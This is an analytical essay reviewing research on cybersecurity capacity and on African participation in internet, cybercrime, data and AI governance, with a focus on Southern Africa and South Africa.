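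The all-or-nothing rule makes it harder for a government to earn a good grade with a few showpiece projects. It also hides progress, since a country can do a lot of work between two reviews and receive the same grade. The grades are also only ranks, and nobody has established that the step from start-up to formative is as large as the step from established to strategic, so an average grade for a country or region doesn't mean much.

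Much of the evidence also comes from people with a stake in the result. An official may want a high grade for prestige, or a low one because it strengthens the case for aid. Mixing groups helps, because a bank's security manager can contradict a ministry official. In a small country, though, they may all know each other and depend on the same projects.

### C3SA's regional assessment

C3SA applied the model both within and outside SADC. According to GCSCC's *Somalia*, the Somali government commissioned a review from C3SA in 2021 with the World Bank's support. Cybil Portal's *CMM Review Ethiopia 2022* lists another review between January and May 2022, which the Norwegian foreign ministry funded.

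C3SA's most ambitious assessment was the *Southern African Development Community Cybersecurity Maturity Report 2021* (2022). It planned to launch the report online on 30 March 2022, according to UCT News' *C3SA to launch the first SADC study on cybersecurity maturity* (2022). The researchers gathered data on each country and held semi-structured interviews with experts where there were gaps. They sorted the material by the model's five dimensions, compared the countries and made recommendations for the region.

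This was a clear improvement on the 2019 mapping. It covered skills, public awareness and technical standards as well as policies and laws, and it used expert interviews specifically to fill gaps. But it did not include group discussions with every sector in all 16 countries, so a state that publishes a lot about its work may look more mature than one that does the same work but publishes less.

The report's catalogue entry names no individual authors. Researchers at C3SA, which Calandro co-directed, compiled it with colleagues from Oxford and the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs. Unlike the 2018 submission, it should not be treated as his own study.

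Several governments have adopted plans since the 2019 mapping. Besides Zambia, Mozambique approved a national policy and strategy in 2021, and Namibia has a strategy for 2022 to 2027. The old finding that only three states had such a document is now badly out of date, but the question of whether governments carry out their plans is still relevant.

### What explains the differences between countries

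*Transnational governance of cybersecurity* (Calderaro and Craig, 2020) offers a useful check on Calandro's explanations. It compares countries around the world using regression analysis, which estimates how strongly each possible cause is associated with national cybersecurity capacity while holding the others constant. Calderaro and Craig used three existing measures of capacity: the 2014 and 2017 editions of the ITU's Global Cybersecurity Index, and an index from Estonia's e-Governance Academy.

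Calderaro and Craig found that the most robust explanation for states building up their cybersecurity was how much scientific and technical knowledge they produced. They found little sign that states did so because they faced hostile rivals or wanted to deter attacks, although many scholars of international relations would expect this. They concluded that donors should put more effort into education and technical skills in newly connected countries.

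This agrees fairly well with Calandro's emphasis on weak institutions and uneven development, and with his call for training in South Africa. It gives less reason to hope that a good strategy document will lead to progress, because a country with few engineers can hire a consultant to write the strategy but will struggle to find people to implement it.

The association may not be causal. Countries that produce a lot of science also tend to have competent civil services, and statistical controls may not fully separate the two. Makridis and Smeets (2019), by contrast, found that a country's international threat environment explained its capacity better than its domestic resources did. Calderaro and Craig reply that that study's threat measure combines population, raw materials and military power, and so reflects a state's strength rather than the danger it faces.

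A more serious difficulty is what the indices measure. ITU's *GCI 2017* (2017) describes its index as a survey of member states' "commitment" to cybersecurity, in areas such as law, technical measures and cooperation. Calandro had complained in a footnote to the ICASA submission that the index covered only laws and policies on paper. The 2017 index ranked South Africa 58th in the world and sixth in Africa, and placed it in the leading group for commitment, while he was describing a government that could not coordinate its ministries. If he was right about the index, Calderaro and Craig have partly explained why some countries produce more cybersecurity policy, a limitation their work shares with his 2019 mapping.

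Direct measures of insecurity exist. Calderaro and Craig cite work by Asghari and colleagues (2015) on botnets, networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely. Infection rates were most closely related to a country's use of pirated software and its level of technological development. Pirated copies often miss security updates, and a national strategy can't fix that unless people can afford genuine software. CyberGreen, which Research ICT Africa cites, counts the machines in each country that attackers could use to flood other networks with traffic.

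These measures miss much, including fraud and data leaks, and a country's numbers can change for reasons unrelated to policy. Still, researchers could compare the numbers before and after a country adopts a strategy or receives a large aid project, and with those of similar countries that did neither. This would test capacity building far better than counting strategies again, and it would not depend on whether five people agreed to be interviewed.

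## Who takes part in global rules for the internet, data and AI

Calandro's earlier work helps to explain why Southern African governments did not write most of the cybersecurity rules they were struggling to carry out. Before he specialised in cybersecurity, he studied who attends internet governance meetings and who has any influence there.

### The forums and who attends them

Calandro, Gillwald and Zingales, in *Mapping Multistakeholderism in Internet Governance*, covered UN and trade bodies, the African Union, half a dozen regional organisations and the technical bodies that run Africa's part of the network. They worked from documents and interviews in 2013. Four of the forums matter most for their argument:

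| Forum | What it deals with | Who decides | African participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITU | Telecoms rules and standards | Member states, with one vote each | Governments active, civil society nearly absent |
| ICANN, a non-profit company in California | Domain names and internet addresses | Its board, with advice from governments and others | Many government delegates, few of whom spoke |
| AfriNIC | Internet addresses in Africa | Its board, after a discussion open to anyone | Few governments |
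| IGF | Any internet policy question | Nobody, as it only holds discussions | Governments doubtful of its use |

Google and Canada's International Development Research Centre paid for the study, and Nicolo Zingales, a legal scholar, joined it as a Google policy fellow. The funding doesn't seem to have made the study much less critical of Google. It quotes at length an interviewee who counts the company among the internet's "powerful global predators".

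Multistakeholder governance has no standard procedure. The paper starts from a US official's definition, which calls for openness and consensus but leaves unclear how to decide whether consensus exists. At the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards, the chair of a working group judges whether there is "rough consensus", sometimes by asking people to hum. Anyone who disagrees can appeal to the chair, then to the chair's superior, and then to two higher boards.

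The paper also uses five tests of democracy from the political scientist Robert Dahl. People should have an equal chance to take part, enough information to do so, control over the agenda, an equal vote when it matters, and a right to belong. ICANN did well on the last test but badly on some of the others. An African member of its governmental committee told the researchers that at least 20 African representatives came to every meeting but contributed little to the debate. In four years, only Kenya's government had played a meaningful part in making policy.

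That is one insider's impression, and the interviews weren't always reliable. The authors also repeat a statement that ICANN's board had no African members, although Mike Silber, a South African lawyer, had sat on it since 2009. Firmer evidence comes from ICANN's 2012 sale of new top-level domains, the endings of web addresses such as ".com". Africans submitted 17 of the 1,930 applications, compared with 911 from North America. Each application cost $185,000, though, so the gap probably has more to do with money than with interest.

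Nobody barred Africans from these forums, but someone has to pay for the flights, follow technical arguments (usually in English) and come back for the next meeting. Large companies employ people to do this. The system relied on internet companies and campaign groups to take part, and many African countries had few that could send anyone.

Calandro and colleagues found that the poorest countries' governments preferred the ITU, which gave them technical help and a vote. Their citizens had less reason to like it, because civil society groups needed their government's approval to join and most documents required a password and a fee. Moving decisions to the ITU would therefore give African governments more power without necessarily giving African citizens more. Phrases like "African participation" tend to obscure this difference.

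The proposals are weaker than the diagnosis. The authors endorse calls for more inclusive and transparent institutions, which few people would oppose, without explaining who should pay for them. They are more convincing on national policy. If governments made it easier to build internet businesses and civil society groups at home, they would eventually have more people to send abroad.

Some of the institutions have changed since. The US government gave up its contract with ICANN in 2016, which answered part of the complaint that African governments were advising an American contractor. AfriNIC's open procedures, which the authors describe in detail, did not prevent the organisation from being paralysed. It fell into a long legal fight with a company that held millions of its addresses, had no functioning board from 2022, and went into receivership in 2023. It did not elect a new board until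 September 2025.

### Money, skill or priorities

Calandro presented a survey of 41 African stakeholders at the IGF in Istanbul in September 2014. According to the transcript, IGF's *Multistakerism in Africa* (2014), respondents named lack of money as the main obstacle to taking part, and some did not know when or where the meetings were held. They considered the African IGF the most effective forum for African concerns, ahead of the global and national IGFs, although none of these forums makes decisions.

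Omobola Johnson, Nigeria's communications minister, was on the panel and disagreed. "It's not really about financial resources," she said. She said African organisations and governments needed to be able to argue their case once they arrived, and that many had more urgent business than internet governance. Nigeria had just hosted the African IGF, and she recalled that only two or three governments were represented.

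Her example is a good one, because a meeting in Africa should be cheaper for African governments to attend than one in Istanbul. The survey may also have overstated how much cost keeps people away. People who answer questions about internet governance are already interested in it, so cost is likely their main obstacle, but it can't be the main obstacle for an official who has never thought of going.

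Other panellists pointed to politics at home. Gillwald doubted that governments which rarely consulted their own citizens would start doing so at international meetings. Anriette Esterhuysen, of the Association for Progressive Communications, suspected that some large companies preferred things as they were because they already had access to ministers.

In *Stakeholders' Involvement and Participation in the Internet Governance Ecosystem*, written for the University of Pennsylvania's Internet Policy Observatory, Calandro (2015) again objected that the multistakeholder model often rests on "assumptions from more mature markets and Western democracies". The abstract closely follows the introduction to the earlier study, so the two papers are better read as one continuing argument than as independent findings.

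He was more direct in a post for the London School of Economics that December. Only seven African states, two of them from SADC (Mauritius and Seychelles), had commented on the UN's review of ten years of work on the information society. Calandro wrote that the least developed countries seemed "far more comfortable" in organisations of sovereign states. Many African members were largely silent at ICANN and the IGF but could influence the ITU "by voting en bloc".

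He also credited African governments with veto power at the ITU, which overstates their power. Africa had 54 of the ITU's 193 members (28%), a large bloc that still needs allies to win or block a majority vote.

His remedies had become more practical by then. He wanted more research capacity in Africa, better remote access to meetings, and stronger leadership. He also wanted organisers to schedule national, regional and global meetings so that each could inform the next. Remote access has since become routine, but it hasn't been enough. Only one of the seven panellists in his 2023 IGF session was from Africa.

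### Southern Africa at the UN

The UN first took up cybersecurity in small groups of government experts, in which most countries had no seat. South Africa was the only African member of the 2009–10 group. It was absent from the next three and returned for the sixth, alongside Kenya, Mauritius and Morocco. In December 2018 the General Assembly also created an open-ended working group, which any member state could join.

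Calandro and Berglund found in their 2019 study that most SADC states missed the working group's meeting that September. Eight of the 16 SADC states did vote for a Russian-sponsored resolution to start drafting a global treaty on cybercrime, while three abstained, five cast no vote and none voted against. Most Western governments opposed the resolution because they already had the Budapest Convention and feared that a new treaty would legitimise censorship.

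The two records measure different things. Every SADC state has diplomats in New York, and one of them can cast a vote in a minute. Following a week of debate about international law takes preparation and probably a specialist from the capital. A government may have too few staff to follow the debate and still know exactly how it wants to vote.

In its summary of a meeting on cyber policy in southern Africa, ORF America (2022) considered attendance at UN talks important so that the results would reflect the region's priorities and models of governance. But governments in the region don't all have the same model, and some of their citizens would prefer a different one from their government's.

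South Africa gives the best reason to see these positions as political choices. In *South African Digital Sovereignty at the Crossroad of Securitization and Development*, Calandro calls it a "swing state" that both the United States and China want on their side. It had led the UN's expert group on cybercrime since 2011. At the working group, it raised the gender gap in internet access, objected to governments stockpiling software flaws, and asked for a longer-term plan that included binding law. Yet in 2020 it abstained on a Russian proposal to extend the working group for five years. It favoured a two-year extension and wanted to concentrate on norms that states had already accepted.

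Calandro concludes that South Africa leans towards binding rules made at the UN. According to a Carnegie Endowment paper on the country's cyber strategy, domestic politics and the success of digital development are likely to shape its later positions. Weak capacity hardly explains South Africa's diplomacy, since its diplomats were running the meetings, though it explains the country's trouble training its police much better.

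The Carnegie Endowment paper also recommends that the United States focus on helping South Africa build cyber capacity. Donors may therefore hope for influence as well as better security, so a government that accepts their training has reason to ask what they expect in return.

### Voluntary norms or binding treaties

Calandro and Berglund advised SADC states to coordinate better and carry out the existing voluntary norms before taking on binding treaties. UN experts agreed on 11 such norms in 2015. Under these norms, for example, states should not attack another country's incident response teams or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. Many of the norms require practical work at home, since a government without a response team can't do much about an attack launched from its own networks.

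This is sensible advice for states with few specialists. A new treaty takes years to negotiate and then needs laws, trained officials and money, and signing one that a country can't implement may only look like progress. But there are also good arguments for a treaty. A small state can't retaliate against a powerful one that ignores a voluntary norm, so it has more to gain from law. A treaty can also give a ministry a reason to demand money for cybersecurity, which a voluntary norm rarely does.

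The larger problem is that the norms and a cybercrime treaty serve different purposes. The norms mainly cover how states behave. They would not help a detective in Lusaka obtain a suspect's account records from a company in another country, which is what a cybercrime treaty is for. Advice to begin with norms therefore doesn't settle whether SADC states should have backed the Russian resolution. On cybercrime, their choice was between joining the Budapest Convention, which others had written, and negotiating a new treaty on which they had a vote.

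An Algerian diplomat, Faouzia Boumaiza Mebarki, chaired the negotiations for the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote in December 2024. Countries that join the convention must outlaw a list of offences, keep a contact point available 24 hours a day, and help each other collect electronic evidence of serious crimes, defined as those with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

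Human rights groups dislike that definition, because a government can set a four-year sentence for insulting the president and then ask other countries for evidence. A state may refuse if it has good grounds to believe the request is meant to punish someone for their political opinions, but the convention leaves that judgement to the state. The worry is serious in a region where Zambians have already gone to court over a cybercrime law.

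The convention opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, and several SADC states signed, including South Africa. Their votes in 2019 evidently reflected a lasting interest. But a state is bound only after it ratifies, and the convention needs 40 ratifications to take effect. South Africa's signature is weak evidence that it will ratify, given its long delay in ratifying the Budapest Convention.

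Calandro predicted that a UN treaty would probably not create a framework very different from the Budapest Convention. He was largely right about the police powers and core offences, which the drafters took from Budapest with few changes. But if the two treaties are so similar, the long dispute over them was mostly about who writes the rules, the question Calandro had been studying throughout.

African governments have also coordinated better since 2019. In early 2024 the African Union adopted a common position on how international law applies in cyberspace. With one agreed text, its 55 member states don't each need a team of international lawyers in New York, though they still need someone to argue for the text there.

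### Data that crosses borders

According to GFCE, Calandro advised the UN Development Programme's (UNDP) Global Centre for Technology, Innovation and Sustainable Development on data flows. In February 2021, the centre, a joint venture with the Singapore government, published UNDP's *Enabling Cross-Border Data Flow*, which deals with Southeast Asia. The paper's opening pages and acknowledgements name no author, so its recommendations belong to UNDP rather than to Calandro.

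UNDP (2021) warned that data flows can be extractive, with poorer countries supplying data and getting little back while countries with the skills and infrastructure become hubs that store and analyse it. UNDP still advised against data localisation rules, which keep data inside a country, because they make it harder for local firms to expand abroad.

The two parts of this position are hard to reconcile. Neither removing data localisation rules nor keeping them gives a poor country engineers, and if the rules are removed, its data may still leave. UNDP itself pointed out that the location of data may matter less than who can access and control it. A server in Johannesburg, for example, can belong to a foreign company.

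Calandro gives his own views in his chapter on South Africa. A 2021 draft government policy declared that data generated in South Africa would belong to the country, wherever the company that collected it was based. Calandro found this heavily state-centred and thought it might obstruct trade under Africa's new free trade agreement. As an alternative, he pointed to South Africa's existing data protection law, which lets personal data leave the country if, for example, the recipient must protect it to an equivalent standard. The government published a much softer final policy in 2024.

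He was more sympathetic to South Africa's position on digital trade. Since 1998, members of the World Trade Organization had agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as downloaded software. South Africa and India wanted to end this, partly because countries that import most of their digital services lose revenue. Calandro cites an estimate of 542 million rand a year for South Africa and calls it 1% of the country's tax revenue in 2017, but it is about 0.05%, since South Africa collected more than a trillion rand in tax. The loss might grow with digital trade, but for now it is a poor reason to risk a dispute. His other suggestion, to help South African firms sell more online abroad, is more promising.

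### Artificial intelligence

Calandro's known comments on AI are brief. In 2019, he and Berglund wrote that technology companies promote AI in Africa, and cited reports of its use in surveillance. In his chapter, Calandro lists AI with semiconductors, cloud computing and other technologies that South Africa mainly uses rather than makes. Drawing on the American scholar Cliff Kupchan, he suggests that the country may have to choose between American and Chinese suppliers. He does not say in these comments how AI should be governed, so whether his arguments apply to AI governance depends on other people's evidence.

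In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI looked at seven international AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African countries south of the Sahara to sign the declaration from the first AI safety summit, held in Britain in 2023. None of the three belongs to the Southern African Development Community (SADC).

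In *Priorities for Africa*, a brief for the Stimson Center in Washington, Tombe and Kilungu (2026) call for stronger regional and national responses to AI in addition to global rules, much as Calandro and his colleagues did for the internet in 2013. In Tombe's summary, Africa is more exposed than other regions to harm from AI but has limited infrastructure and influence, and global rules alone won't be enough.

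ICANN and the IGF were open even to people who couldn't afford to come, whereas the British government chose whom to invite to its AI summit. In talks on AI, the first obstacle for African governments has often been getting invited. Calandro's argument about open forums fits better at the UN, which decided in August 2025 to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue for all member states. South Africa has also shown that a government can influence such talks once it is included. As president of the G20 in 2025, it created a task force on AI and put African development on its agenda.

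African governments have produced many plans for AI. The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which its executive council endorsed in July 2024, presents AI as a "strategic asset" for the continent's development goals and promises new industries and well-paid jobs. *Strategy as Governance*, a 2025 study by the legal scholars Yilma and Wodajo, treats such strategies as the main form that AI governance has taken in Africa.

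Calandro's experience with cybersecurity is a reason for caution about AI strategies. South Africa had an elaborate cybersecurity framework years before it had the people to run it, and an AI strategy is at least as easy to write and as hard to staff. A strategy may still be a reasonable first step, since a government that passes a detailed AI law too early could use scarce skills to enforce rules that soon go out of date. Whether a government has a strategy is therefore weak evidence for or against its ability to govern AI. The number of officials it has assigned to the work, and what they can refuse, would be more useful to know.

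Even a well-staffed ministry would have limited influence over AI companies. A government can vote on a cybercrime treaty, but the firms that build the most capable AI systems decide for themselves how to train and release them. Those firms' home governments have far more power over them than Botswana or Malawi does. A southern African regulator can set conditions for using these systems in its country's banks and clinics, but if the market is small, the company may decide not to sell there.
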